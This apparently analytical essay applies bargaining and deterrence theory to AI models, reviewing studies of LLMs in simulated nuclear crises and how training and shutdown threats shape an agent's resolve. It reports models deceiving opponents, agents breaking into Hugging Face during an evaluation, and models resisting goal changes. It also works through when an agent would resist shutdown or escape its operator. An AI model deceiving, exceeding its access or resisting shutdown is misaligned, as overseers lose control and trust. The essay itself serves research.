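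The sample is also very small. If deadlines made no difference to GPT-5.2, a split as uneven as 0–4 without them and 6–2 with them would still occur by chance about 6% of the time. The mix of opponents also changed, with GPT-5.2 playing Gemini 3 Flash once without a deadline and five times with one. But against Claude Sonnet 4, it went from three losses without a deadline to three wins with one, so the change in opponents does not explain the whole difference.

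### A reputation for restraint

Payne thinks GPT-5.2 lost its open-ended games because its opponents learned that they could safely attack it. It usually did what it had signalled, and it usually signalled restraint. Across the tournament, opponents rated its resolve as highly credible 51% of the time, more often than for either of the other models, but they expected it to reliably hold back. In one alliance game, GPT-5.2 warned that it would respond to nuclear use with "appropriate measures" but did no more than signal. Claude Sonnet 4, which had already used a tactical nuclear weapon, wrote that this was the moment to break its opponent's resolve.

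This fits Powell's model of brinkmanship, in which a state will run more risk if it thinks its opponent is weak. But GPT-5.2 would probably have lost many of these games even if its opponents had ignored its reputation, because territory always went to whichever side took the stronger action. Its restraint also did not draw the most extreme attacks. In the alliance scenario, Claude Sonnet 4's game against GPT-5.2 peaked at a nuclear strike on a military base in the opponent's homeland, while its game against Gemini 3 Flash reached threats against cities.

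Claude Sonnet 4 managed its reputation more successfully. When its actions scored below 200, they matched its signals 84% of the time. Between 200 and 500, they went beyond its signals 70% of the time. An opponent that trusted its early signals would therefore underestimate how far it would escalate later. Gemini 3 Flash's actions matched its signals only half the time overall. They sometimes went beyond its signals at low levels of escalation as well as high ones, so opponents found it hard to predict. Payne told Axios he was surprised by how easily the models grasped the potential of deception.

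Payne also argues that credibility can speed up a conflict when both sides have it. The evidence is three games, one for each model playing against itself. Claude Sonnet 4 had high credibility on both sides, and its game ended on turn 7. GPT-5.2 also had high credibility on both sides, but its game lasted all 40 turns and never went beyond nuclear signalling. Gemini 3 Flash had low credibility on both sides, and its game ended on turn 9. These games give no reason to think that mutual credibility makes conflicts faster or slower. They better fit Payne's narrower point that it matters what each side is credibly committed to doing.

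### Nuclear threats and accidents

Opponents de-escalated after 25% of the 268 nuclear-level actions for which Payne could observe a response. That total includes announcements that a country was considering nuclear weapons. *Shall we play a game?* (Payne, 2026), a shorter account for King's College London, applies the 25% to tactical nuclear use alone, and Axios reported it similarly. For tactical nuclear use or above, the paper gives 18% in one place and 14% (4 of 28 cases) in another. All three figures are low, but Payne gives no comparable rate for conventional actions, so we cannot tell whether nuclear actions made opponents more or less likely to back down.

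Payne calls this a failure of deterrence, but in Schelling's terms a country that attacks to make its opponent back down is attempting compellence. Evidence of deterrence would be attacks that opponents considered but never made, which the 25% figure doesn't count. Payne also concludes that nuclear weapons worked for compellence, because the side using them gained territory. But under the rules, that side gained the territory whether or not its opponent gave way, so these gains were closer to seizures than to successful threats.

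The conditional threats in the games test compellence and deterrence together more directly. Payne found 285 statements of the form "if you do this, I will do that", and opponents de-escalated on the next turn after 27% of them. GPT-5.2 made 241 of the threats and often failed to back them up. Claude Sonnet 4 made 34, and its actions matched its words more closely. Yet opponents de-escalated at almost the same rate, after 27% of GPT-5.2's threats and 29% of Claude's. Their next-turn responses therefore show no sign that they were learning to ignore GPT-5.2's threats.

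An all-out nuclear attack occurred three times, but two were accidents in which the simulation replaced GPT-5.2's choice with an attack on cities. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning in one case and a series of tactical strikes in the other. Only Gemini 3 Flash chose an all-out attack, on the fourth turn of a first-strike game. Payne explains this clearly, but his table of how often each model reached all-out war still shows 14% of games for GPT-5.2 and 7% for Gemini 3 Flash. A reader who looked only at the table would think GPT-5.2 was more willing to launch such an attack.

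Accidents occurred in 46 turns across 18 of the 21 games, and every one made an action more escalatory than the model had intended. No model told its opponent that an escalation had been unintended, although Payne's prompts had raised the possibility. Models usually treated their opponents' accidents as deliberate. After one of its own accidents, GPT-5.2 wrote that its opponent, Beta, might now believe GPT-5.2 was willing to escalate unpredictably.

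In Schelling's theory, accidents endanger both sides and so give them a reason to settle. In Payne's game, an accident made one side's action stronger and might frighten the other, but it became a shared disaster only if both sides reached all-out war on the same turn. The tournament therefore provides little evidence about how models would behave if continuing a crisis put both players at risk.

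### Aggressors and defenders

Payne made State A the aggressor in every game. In the 18 games between different models, the aggressor won ten and the defender won eight. A fair coin tossed 18 times would come up heads at least ten times about 41% of the time, so this is weak evidence for the modest but consistent aggressor's advantage that Payne describes. The result is compatible with aggressors winning anywhere from about a third to three-quarters of such games in the long run.

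More games of the same kind would not solve the problem, because the design hardly gives either side a status quo to defend. Both sides began equal or almost equal on territory, and in the contest over minerals, neither owned the deposits. The players moved simultaneously, so the aggressor did not have to take the first dangerous step while the defender waited. Payne also told both sides that they had vital interests and would suffer badly by backing down. Almost everything that might make a real defender more resolved was either missing or the same for both players.

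State A was also always Alpha, which had the larger nuclear arsenal, the smaller army and the more cautious leader. If defenders had won nearly every game, it could have been because of Beta's 140 divisions or its premier's reputation for unpredictability. Accidents also affected State A more often, on 34 turns compared with 12 for State B. Payne attributes this to the aggressor choosing nuclear-level actions more often.

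The models' statements did not always match the roles Payne had assigned them. In one game, GPT-5.2 played State A, the official aggressor, but publicly declared its objective to be "restoration of the status quo ante". This may have been sincere or an attempt to look reasonable, and governments make such statements for both reasons. Either way, the label "aggressor" is a poor guide to which player saw itself as defending something.

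Two scenarios came closer to testing the status-quo advantage by setting a rising power against a declining one that dominated the existing order. Payne reports that the rising powers talked about seizing their opportunity and the declining powers about preserving their credibility, but he doesn't report how often each kind won. The excerpts he quotes show that Claude Sonnet 4 beat GPT-5.2 twice while playing the declining power. When Claude Sonnet 4 played itself, the rising power won after being almost four points behind. The two wins for the declining power are little evidence of a status-quo advantage, because Claude Sonnet 4 also won all its other open-ended games against rival models. In the scenario where Beta was rising, State A, the supposed aggressor, was the declining power and so was defending the existing order.

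The tournament therefore provides no evidence for or against a status-quo advantage among language models. A better test would give one side the territory at the start, require the other to act first, and have each model play both roles with identical forces.

Payne also uses the results to question the value of nuclear superiority, because GPT-5.2 had 57% of the nuclear power in open-ended games that it lost. But the game's rules made territory depend mainly on which side took the stronger action and much less on how many weapons each side had, so the result adds nothing to the dispute between Kroenig and his critics.

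### Models as stand-ins for human leaders

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, an article in War on the Rocks, reject two conclusions that commentators drew from Payne's results. Some took the results as proof that AI would create dangerous new paths to escalation if armed forces built it into their decision systems. Others took them as a sign that AI could transform wargaming by exploring strategic options cheaply and automatically. Panda and Reddie argue that wargames are meant to study human judgement, including how advisers argue, which intelligence they ignore and how they later explain their reasoning, whereas games between language models produce data about language models. On this view, we cannot learn from Payne's tournament whether a president would use nuclear weapons over Taiwan.

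This seems right, and Payne largely agrees that researchers would first have to establish where models reason like people and where they do not. The objection is much weaker when the question is how AI systems themselves behave under threat, because the models are then the subject of the study.

Panda and Reddie are not surprised that the models escalated. The best-known books on nuclear strategy, by Schelling, Brodie, Jervis and others, are mostly about threats, commitment and resolve. Much less has been published on how to end a nuclear war after limited use, or on how to live with a defeat. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on others believing them, while officials express doubts in private. The published text that models learn from therefore overstates how much resolve there really is.

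Panda and Reddie consider this explanation plausible but have not tested it. It could explain a general tendency to escalate, but it explains the differences between the models less well. All three developers presumably trained their models on many of the same books and articles, yet GPT-5.2 was restrained in the open-ended games and the other two were not. Payne suspects that RLHF made GPT-5.2 more restrained, though he cannot check this from outside OpenAI.

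### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

Jensen and colleagues, at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (an American think tank) and the company Scale AI, used standalone scenarios instead of a back-and-forth game, which let them collect far more data. Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 short scenarios. Of these, 76 concern escalation in a crisis, and the rest are divided equally among arms control, whether to build nuclear weapons, and how to respond when another country tries to build them. The researchers varied which country had to decide and added sentences to some scenarios, which produced 9,514 prompts. Eight models from American and Chinese developers answered each prompt five times, giving about 380,000 responses.

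In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, the threat or use of conventional force, or the threat or use of nuclear force. The share of responses that chose one of the two nuclear options ranged from 8% for ERNIE 4.5 to 23% for GLM-4.7, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these responses recommended a threat. Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its responses, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never recommended it.

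Payne's 95% is a share of games, each containing many decisions, while the benchmark's figures, which look much more reassuring, are shares of single decisions. If each of two players independently had a 2% chance of using nuclear weapons on every turn, a 15-turn game would have a 45% chance of at least one use. Real decisions in a crisis are not independent, because one side's escalation changes the other's situation. The benchmark cannot show how that process develops, since it stops after one decision. Payne also tested an older Claude model, so changes in the model may partly explain the difference between the two Claude results.

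The models' tendency to escalate in a crisis did not carry over to other subjects. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was among the least forceful models in a crisis, but it refused to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven models. When asked whether to build nuclear weapons, every model advised against it at least 99% of the time.

The models were also inconsistent. All five answers to the same escalation prompt agreed only 43% of the time, ranging from 25% for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 72% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. For 24% of the prompts, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Some of this variation is expected, because Jensen and colleagues ran the models at a setting that allows randomness and reordered the options each time. Even the most consistent model on escalation, Gemini 3.1 Pro, recommended nuclear use more often than any other model, although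 it also recommended no escalation most often.

This inconsistency complicates the idea of resolve. The critical-risk formula assumes that a government has one threshold in a given crisis, which an opponent may not know but can try to discover. A model that threatens nuclear war in some runs of the same crisis but not in others behaves as if its threshold changed between runs. An opponent that had seen it back down once could not be confident that it would do so again.

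The nuclear-option rate depended heavily on which country the models were advising. In otherwise identical scenarios, the average across all eight models was 31% for North Korea, 20% for Pakistan and 10% for the United States. The differences may come from stereotypes or from information about each country's policy. Pakistan, for instance, does threaten early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack. Jensen and colleagues do not call the differences bias, because that would require knowing the right answer for each country.

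Changing the description of the stakes had a smaller effect. The researchers added sentences saying that the country's survival was at stake and mentioning a nuclear strike on strategic targets as a possible response. This raised the nuclear-option rate by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek-V3.2, 4.2 for GPT-5.2 and 4.1 for GLM-4.7, with no significant change for the other five models. When the added text mentioned a tactical strike instead, only DeepSeek-V3.2's rate changed significantly. GPT-5.2's behavior changed much more in Payne's deadline games, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that being close to defeat with no turns left affects it more than being told its country's survival is at stake.

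The benchmark mainly compares models, subjects, countries and wordings. Like Payne's tournament, it does not show whether defenders of the status quo behave differently from challengers. Jensen and colleagues also had no human experts answer the scenarios, so they cannot say whether 8% or 23% is high.

They checked whether their fixed lists of options were forcing the models' choices. For a small sample of scenarios, they added "None of the above" and asked for an alternative. Models took this option in 12 of 64 responses on escalation, often suggesting a mixture such as diplomacy backed by pressure. On arms control they took it in 14 of 24, always proposing conditional cooperation. These numbers are small, but they give another reason to doubt that the models in Payne's games were incapable of compromise, since his rules never let them propose a compromise that counted.

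## How training sets an AI agent's stakes and resolve

A state's stakes in a dispute come from its territory, its need to survive, its domestic politics and its history, and a government inherits most of them. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues goals by taking actions over many steps. It has no territory or voters, so what counts for it as winning, conceding or disaster depends on its training and instructions. The people who build and deploy an agent therefore set, intentionally or not, its W, S and D in the critical-risk formula.

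### Where an agent's stakes come from

Developers first train a model to predict human text. This stage, called pretraining, teaches the model what people and governments tend to want and fear, but it does not give the model one set of stakes, because the text contains opposing sides of disputes. Later training and instructions draw on this knowledge. Jensen and colleagues reviewed a small sample of answers in detail and found that a quarter of those written for China invoked its policy of never using nuclear weapons first. Naming China in the prompt was apparently enough to bring in the policy.

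Developers next use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train the model towards answers that human raters prefer. Raters tend to mark down aggressive or dangerous answers. An agent trained this way may treat escalation as bad in itself, which lowers W for any victory that requires escalation.

Developers also train agents by letting them attempt tasks and scoring the results. If success scores 1 and everything else scores 0, conceding is no better than disaster, so the critical risk is 100%, as it was for a model that cared only about winning Payne's tournament. The developer would have to score a disaster at −9 to lower the critical risk to 10%, and at −99 to lower it to 1%. The penalty has an effect only if disasters happen during training and the scoring program detects them. Partial credit for stopping also lowers the critical risk, because it raises S. If a disaster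 scores −9, giving half a point to an agent that stops and reports failure cuts its critical risk from 10% to 5%.

An AI agent's task can create stakes. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, investigated and reported in August that the agents' main motive seemed to be to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked. If so, the target mattered to them because of the test, and anyone at Hugging Face who considered only what its systems were worth to an ordinary thief would have misjudged the danger. A defender faces a similar problem when officers seize worthless land to advance their careers. METR inferred the motive from what the agents did and wrote, and one incident cannot show how often tasks have this effect.

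Developers also publish specifications of how their models should behave and train the models to follow them. This training can change how much an agent loses by being shut down. If shutdown counts as a loss of 20 in the base example, and conceding means being shut down, S falls from 0 to −20 and the agent's critical risk rises from 10% to 30%. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) says that the model must not pursue self-preservation or avoid shutdown as an end in itself. The constitution Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 says they should not undermine people's ability to correct, retrain or shut them down, though they may object openly. An agent that fully absorbed either document would have no stake of its own in survival, which is usually a state's greatest stake. But a specification describes what the developer wants, and only tests of behaviour can show how much of it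 the training achieved. An agent might also resist shutdown because it cannot finish its task once switched off.

Finally, the operator, the person or company using the agent, can change all three values within seconds by writing a prompt that specifies what the agent is defending, when time runs out and what would count as a catastrophe. The prompt can also set the reference point by describing what the agent already has. Editing a sentence can therefore change an agent's sense of what belongs to it, while a government's may take decades to change.

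### RLHF as a threshold for escalation

In his 2026 study of simulated nuclear crises, Payne suggests that RLHF gave GPT-5.2 a high threshold for escalation but did not forbid it. The difference can be put in terms of critical risk. Suppose training adds a penalty, c, that the agent feels whenever it escalates. It should then stand firm only if

r ≤ (W − S − c)/(W − D).

In the base example, a penalty of 6 lowers the critical risk from 10% to 4%, so the agent looks very restrained. If a deadline then makes conceding equivalent to final defeat, S falls to −10 and the critical risk rises to 14%. It would be 20% without the penalty, but the agent still takes risks it would have refused before. A ban would be a penalty so large that no fall in S could outweigh it.

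GPT-5.2's behaviour fits the threshold version quite well. By choice or by accident, it reached the level of tactical nuclear use or higher in only one of the six times it played a side without a deadline, but in all eight times with one. In one open-ended game it gave its objective as recovering territory "while avoiding a spiral into actual nuclear employment". It also showed some restraint under deadlines. It never deliberately chose all-out nuclear war, and when it ordered multiple nuclear strikes on the last turn of one game, it limited them to military targets in the disputed territory. But in another game it deliberately chose a final nuclear warning, just short of all-out nuclear war.

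Payne says nobody outside OpenAI can prove that RLHF caused this pattern, because the training details are not public. The model might already have been unusually cautious after pretraining, or another stage of training might have produced the restraint. Google and Anthropic presumably also train their models on human preferences, yet neither of their models showed the same restraint. Researchers could test the explanation by having one model play the same games before and after RLHF, but outsiders cannot do this with GPT-5.2.

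Researchers can make this comparison roughly, using models that developers publish at both stages. Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, gave small open models a 13-question test that financial planners use to measure risk tolerance. They used prompts with a neutral, risk-taking or cautious tone. The table shows two models before and after instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. A higher score means more risk tolerance.

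| Model | Neutral prompt | Risk-taking prompt | Cautious prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, before tuning | 27.8 | 31.2 | 21.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, after tuning | 25.6 | 42.2 | 14.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, before tuning | 26.9 | 38.2 | 17.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, after tuning | 22.7 | 44.6 | 15.9 |

Both models became slightly more cautious by default, and prompts could push them much further in either direction. This loosely resembles Payne's idea of a restraint that circumstances can overcome, but it is weak support for that idea. A tuned model may score higher after a risk-taking prompt simply because it follows instructions better, whereas a deadline is not an instruction to take risks. The questions were also about money, and the comparison doesn't separate the effects of RLHF from those of other training.

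### Measurements of loss aversion

In the earlier example based on prospect theory, the defender had an advantage mainly because the challenger gave extra weight to losses. Economists measure this weight with a number called λ, which is 1 if losses and gains of the same size count equally and 2 if losses count double. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026), a study of where decision biases in language models come from, estimates λ with lotteries that pair a possible gain of $6 with possible losses of different sizes. If a model accepts a possible loss of $4 but refuses one of $5, the estimate is the average of 6/4 and 6/5, or 1.35.

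Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, found little loss aversion in nine models that had been trained further after pretraining. Each model chose repeatedly between a sure amount and a 50-50 gamble, with sums from £0.20 to £12. Estimates of λ, the loss-aversion coefficient, ranged from 0.88 to 1.59. For people, a widely used estimate is 2.25, and a recent review of many studies found about 1.96. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports a λ of about 1 for versions of the Qwen3 model that reason before answering.

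The next table applies these figures to the base example but omits declining sensitivity to larger amounts. As before, the extra weight does not change the defender's critical risk, which is 10% in every row.

| Weight on losses (λ) | Where the figure comes from | Challenger's critical risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.88 | lowest estimate in Marks and Vollberg | about 11% |
| 1 | no loss aversion | 10% |
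| 1.59 | highest estimate in Marks and Vollberg | about 7% |
| 1.96 | recent review of studies of people | about 5% |
| 2.25 | widely used estimate for people | about 5% |

If the challenger is an agent with a λ near 1, the part of the status-quo advantage that comes from the challenger's loss aversion disappears. The defender may still have an advantage because it has more at stake or because the challenger has to make the first dangerous move.

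Five of the nine models chose largely by average payoff, taking the gamble at least 94% of the time when its average was higher and no more than 10% of the time when it was lower. But these were small sums with stated odds, and nobody knows whether the results would hold for a catastrophe. Average payoffs might be harder for a model to calculate when the prompt describes a border crisis and gives no probabilities.

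Marks and Vollberg also asked the models to rate how winning or losing each amount would feel. When the models rated one outcome at a time, eight of the nine gave gains more intense ratings than equal losses, the opposite of what loss aversion would suggest. Gemini 3 Flash put large gains at the top of the scale but large losses only about halfway down. When two of the models rated all the outcomes together, the difference vanished for one and reversed for the other. The ratings generally explained the models' choices no better than the amounts of money did. Asking a model how bad a loss would feel is therefore a poor way to learn what it would risk to avoid one.

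The preference for gains may begin in pretraining. An earlier version of the experiment included a large Llama model that had only been pretrained, and it rated a £5 gain at about 41 and a £5 loss at about −32. Marks and Vollberg call this result preliminary. It is also slightly puzzling, because a model trained only on human writing might have picked up the human tendency to weigh losses more heavily than gains.

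Models can dislike risk without disliking losses in particular. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had twelve models choose between investments described by their average return and how much the return varied. All twelve were risk averse, but the most cautious penalised variation nearly four times as heavily as the least cautious. The most cautious model's estimated preferences favour an average return of 6% with a standard deviation of 10% over one of 12% with a standard deviation of 30%, while the least cautious model's favour the higher return. If both sides had this kind of caution, it would lower both their critical risks and so would not restore the defender's advantage, but it could matter a great deal if they used models from different companies.

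### Wording and the reference point

An agent can still behave like a government defending what it has if its prompt puts it in that position. Payne (2025), in *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk*, gave five models a safe option, a moderately risky one and a very risky one, all with the same average payoff. Some versions of each scenario described a chance to gain something, and others described a threatened loss. The study collected 2,550 decisions.

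In a border dispute, the models chose the moderately risky option 75% of the time when they faced a loss and 32% of the time when they could gain. In a maritime crisis, the figures were 75% and 45%. They almost never chose the riskiest option in either scenario. In a decision about changing careers, however, the models were more cautious when they faced a loss, choosing the safe option 87% of the time, compared with 42% when they could gain. When Payne gave two of the models only the mathematics of the choice, the difference between losses and gains disappeared.

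Payne's results need not conflict with those of Marks and Vollberg, because the two studies measure different parts of prospect theory. Payne's military scenarios show models taking more risk when they are losing, while λ measures how heavily they weigh a possible loss against a possible gain. In the earlier example, risk-taking over losses helped the defender a little, and the challenger's extra weight on losses helped the defender much more. An agent that took more risk when losing, but didn't give losses extra weight, would fight harder than expected when defending something. It would also be readier than a typical person to challenge for something new.

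The two versions of the sports scenario, which produced Payne's largest effect, differed in more than wording. The team was level in one and 15 points behind in the other. A coach who is 15 points down with two minutes left has good reason to gamble, because a safe play that saves half a point would still lose the game.

If wording sets the reference point, both sides in a dispute can have the advantage of feeling like the defender. One operator can tell its agent to protect an island while the other tells its agent that the same island was stolen and must be recovered. Human governments also disagree about what the status quo is, but they usually have to persuade their own officials and citizens of their version first.

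A model may also show a bias because it is playing the role of someone who has it. *Emulating Aggregate Human Choice Behavior and Biases with GPT Conversational Agents* (2026) reports that models simulating people reproduced the human preference for leaving things as they are, with very little prompting. This does not show that the models have this preference when they are not playing a role. An agent told to think like a cautious president might defend the status quo stubbornly, while the same model told only to maximise a score might give no weight to who held the territory first.

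### How consistent an agent's resolve is

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, which blurs the definite threshold in the critical-risk formula. Buchanan and Foster show that when a model answers with a single label such as A or B, its choices follow the same mathematics that economists use for people with noisy preferences. If the model gives "stand firm" a score that is d higher than "concede", and these are the only two answers it can give, the probability that it stands firm is

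1 / (1 + e^(−d/τ))

where τ, called the temperature, is a setting for how much randomness to allow.

Suppose each unit of value in the base example adds half a point to a model's score. At an 8% risk of war, standing firm is worth 2 more than conceding, so d is 1. With the temperature at 1, the model stands firm 73% of the time. At a 12% risk, just past its critical risk, it still stands firm 27% of the time. Lowering the temperature to 0.2 changes these figures to about 99% and 1%. An operator can therefore make an agent's resolve more or less predictable without changing its values. The formula is less useful for an agent that reasons at length before choosing, because randomness can enter at every step of the reasoning.

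Buchanan and Foster's models always preferred an investment with a higher return and less risk, and if they preferred A to B and B to C, they nearly always preferred A to C. But the strength of a preference depended on things that should not matter. Most of the models strongly favoured one position in the list when the two investments were identical, and adding a third option that was plainly worse changed the odds between the first two. These effects rarely change a choice between very unequal options, but they can decide a close one. A crisis at an agent's critical risk is by definition a close choice, so the order of the options in a report could decide whether the agent stands firm.

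Other evidence points to more stable habits. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, collected nearly 32,000 decisions from seven tournaments of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing. After each round, the match has a known probability of ending.

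Whether cooperating scores more than defecting depends on p, the chance that the match ends after each round. Against an opponent that cooperates until betrayed and then always defects, a player that always cooperates can expect 3/p points, and one that always defects can expect 5 + (1 − p)/p. If p is 10%, the cooperator can expect 30 points and the defector 14. If p is 75%, the cooperator can expect 4 points and the defector about 5.3.

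Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated less as p rose, in 85% of its moves when p was 10%, 77% when it was 25% and 2% when it was 75%. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini cooperated in 88%, 87% and 96% of its moves at the same values, and the tournament's selection rule eliminated it when p was 75%. OpenAI's models cooperated more often than Google's in all seven tournaments. Payne and Alloui-Cros call such patterns "strategic fingerprints", but they ran each main condition only once, with small models that are now old.

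Payne sees striking parallels between these fingerprints and the behaviour of newer models in his nuclear crises. The restraint of OpenAI's models recurs, but other habits do not. Claude 3 Haiku was the most forgiving model in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but Claude Sonnet 4 won its open-ended crises by escalating further than its opponents. GPT-4o mini became more cooperative when matches were likely to be short, while GPT-5.2 became more aggressive as a deadline approached. The comparison is imperfect because the games are different, but it suggests that an opponent should not expect a company's next model to behave like its last one.

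A model can have a distinctive average and still be unpredictable on a given occasion, so the evidence for fingerprints is compatible with the inconsistency between runs that Jensen and colleagues found. In their data, 27 of the 28 pairs of models differed significantly in how they answered the escalation scenarios. But for DeepSeek-V3.2, 78% of the nuclear answers came from prompts to which it also gave a non-nuclear answer. Someone who had studied the model could estimate how often it would threaten nuclear force in a hundred crises but would have much less idea what it would do in the next one.

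### Copying, testing and retraining

Unlike a state's cabinet, an AI agent can be copied, and a developer can run a thousand copies of it. Copies with the same instructions have the same values, so whatever an opponent learns about one applies to all of them. They could also all make the same misjudgement. Running more copies makes it more likely that at least one will behave in a rare way. If each of 100 copies independently had a 3% chance of escalating, the chance that at least one escalated would be 95%.

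A developer can also test an agent's resolve before a crisis by running it through the same simulated crisis ten thousand times, changing one detail at a time. In Powell's model, crises arise because the two sides are uncertain about the balance of resolve. If the opponent can run the same tests, neither side has to guess at it. But the opponent may not have access to the agent or know what its operator has told it. The agent may also behave differently when the stakes are real than it did in the tests.

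Developers can also use training to change how a model treats risks and losses. Wang and colleagues trained six small models to imitate a chooser with a λ of 2.25, the widely used estimate for people. With the better of two training methods, the models matched the chooser in 85% to 93% of new lotteries. A perfect copy would have matched it in about 95%, because the chooser was partly random. Giving the models up to 40 examples in a prompt did not work. Buchanan and Foster also trained an open model to match preset levels of risk aversion with high precision. A developer could in principle use such training to give an agent the human caution about losses that most models seem to lack.

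However, the training may not carry over to a crisis. When Wang and colleagues used lotteries to train models to have different attitudes to risk, the models' answers changed much more on financial questions than on questions about health, ethics or social life. So an agent trained to be cautious with money might not be any more cautious when it faces an ultimatum.

Operators may eventually be able to adjust an agent's caution without retraining it. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a single model trained so that users can set its risk aversion while it is running. The risk in that work is that the model will occasionally produce a very harmful answer, not that a dispute will end in disaster. If the method also worked for disputes, an operator could raise an agent's resolve during a crisis, and an opponent's test of the agent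 from the day before would be out of date.

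## Whether threats can deter an AI agent

A threat can deter an opponent only if the opponent values something the threatener can damage, foresees that defiance would bring that damage, believes the threatener would inflict it, and expects better treatment for complying. Cold War strategists could usually take the first two conditions for granted, because governments wanted to survive and knew what a nuclear weapon would do. Any of the four conditions may fail with an AI agent.

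An operator can threaten to shut an agent down, retrain it or cut off its computing power. The threat matters only if carrying it out would stop the agent from getting something it wants, such as being the one to finish its task. If the agent only wants the task finished, and other copies are working on it, losing one copy makes almost no difference to the agent.

Goldstein argues in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* that AI models already have many of the skills needed to foresee consequences. They can plan, they know something about their own situation, and in a 2024 study GPT-4 did better than people on most tests of working out what others believe. Salib and Goldstein (2026) point in *AI Rights for Human Safety* to experiments in which models resisted attempts to change their goals, which would be hard without some idea of what retraining involves. However, Goldstein notes that AI systems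 often behave unpredictably in situations unlike their training, and a confrontation with humans could easily be one such situation.

Developers constantly test agents in invented scenarios, so an agent has more reason than a government to doubt that a threat is real. For the threat to deter it, the agent must also think that punishment is likely enough to matter. Suppose monitoring catches half of an agent's violations, and the operator, who needs the agent's work, shuts it down after only 30% of those. Each violation then carries a 15% risk of shutdown. Whether that risk deters the agent depends largely on how much better it expects to do by complying.

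### Why a promise can deter as well as a punishment

In the critical-risk formula, W is the value to the agent of getting away with defiance, S is the value of complying, and D is the value of being defeated and shut down. Suppose W is 10 and D is 0. If the agent expects its operator to shut it down even if it complies, S is also 0, and its critical risk is 10/10, or 100%. Even a 99% chance of defeat would not deter it, because the remaining 1% is its only chance of getting anything.

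Salib and Goldstein think that under present law, the threat of a penalty will do little to deter capable AI systems. An AI system is the property of the company that made it, and the company has strong reason to replace a system whose goals don't quite match its own. A system that already expects to be switched off has little more to fear from a penalty.

If complying instead lets the agent keep most of what it wants, so that S is 8, its critical risk falls to 2/10, or 20%. To get the same result from punishment alone, with S still at 0, the operator would have to lower D to −40. The operator may have no punishment that is so much worse for the agent than shutdown. If such agents can suffer, there would also be a strong moral case against trying to inflict one.

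| What the agent expects | W | S | D | Critical risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown whether or not it complies | 10 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Shutdown if it complies, something far worse if it is defeated | 10 | 0 | −40 | 20% |
| To keep most of what it wants if it complies | 10 | 8 | 0 | 20% |
| The same, but with only a 50% chance that the operator keeps the promise | 10 | 4 | 0 | 60% |

As the last row shows, the promise works only if the agent believes it. A company that replaces its models every few months would struggle to persuade a model that good behaviour would keep it running. A state faces the same problem of assurance when it makes a demand.

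### Agents that do not fear shutdown, want too much or dislike risk

Threatening to shut down an agent that is indifferent to shutdown won't deter it, but the agent also has no reason to resist being shut down. Suppose such an agent could finish its task by breaking into a company's servers, and its operator warns that it will shut the agent down if it tries. If the agent considers shutdown no worse than obeying, D equals S and its critical risk is again 100%, so the warning has no effect. But the operator doesn't need to deter the agent if it can notice the break-in and shut the agent down before the damage is done.

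An agent with an unbounded goal, such as making as much money as possible, has more to gain from winning. If W is 1,000 while S stays at 8 and D at 0, its critical risk is 99.2%. It could still be deterred if complying were worth 800, which would lower its critical risk to 20%, as before, but few operators would offer an agent 80% of everything it could hope to seize. An agent with a limited goal is much easier to satisfy. If it wants exactly $10 million and can earn $9.9 million by complying, it will accept at most a 1% risk of ending up with nothing.

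A promise of resources for complying deters an agent more if the agent is risk-averse. Suppose an agent could seize 100 units of computing power, would keep 64 by complying, and would have none if it fought and lost. If it cares only about the average amount, its critical risk, the highest chance of losing it would accept, is 36%. If it values computing power by its square root, the three outcomes are worth 10, 8 and 0, and its critical risk is only 20%, because the extra 36 units add just 2 to the 8 it would get by complying.

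Caution can also work against the operator. Suppose the cautious agent thinks there is an even chance that the operator will break its promise and leave it with nothing. Complying is then worth 4, half of 8. Escaping safely to a rented server with 25 units is worth 5, so the agent escapes. An agent that cares only about averages would stay, because half of 64 is 32, which is more than 25. Risk aversion therefore makes an agent easier to deter only if the agent also trusts the operator to keep its promise.

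### War as a failed bargain

Goldstein considers a larger conflict, a war between humanity and artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do most of the work people do. He assumes that such systems will have goals that conflict with ours, reason strategically and be about as powerful as humans. He then applies the bargaining model of war, which James Fearon set out in 1995. War destroys things the two sides could have shared, so there is usually a settlement both would prefer to fighting. The model is meant to explain why they sometimes fail to reach it.

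Suppose each side has a 50% chance of winning a war that would destroy 20% of what they are fighting over. On average, each would get 0.5 × 0.8, or 40% of the original total. Any division that gives each side more than 40% is better for both than fighting.

No settlement is possible if both sides are too optimistic. If each thinks it has a 70% chance of winning, each expects 56% from war, and no division can give both that much. If each puts its chance at 60%, each expects 48%, and an even split still works. In this example, a deal becomes impossible only when the two estimates add up to more than 125%.

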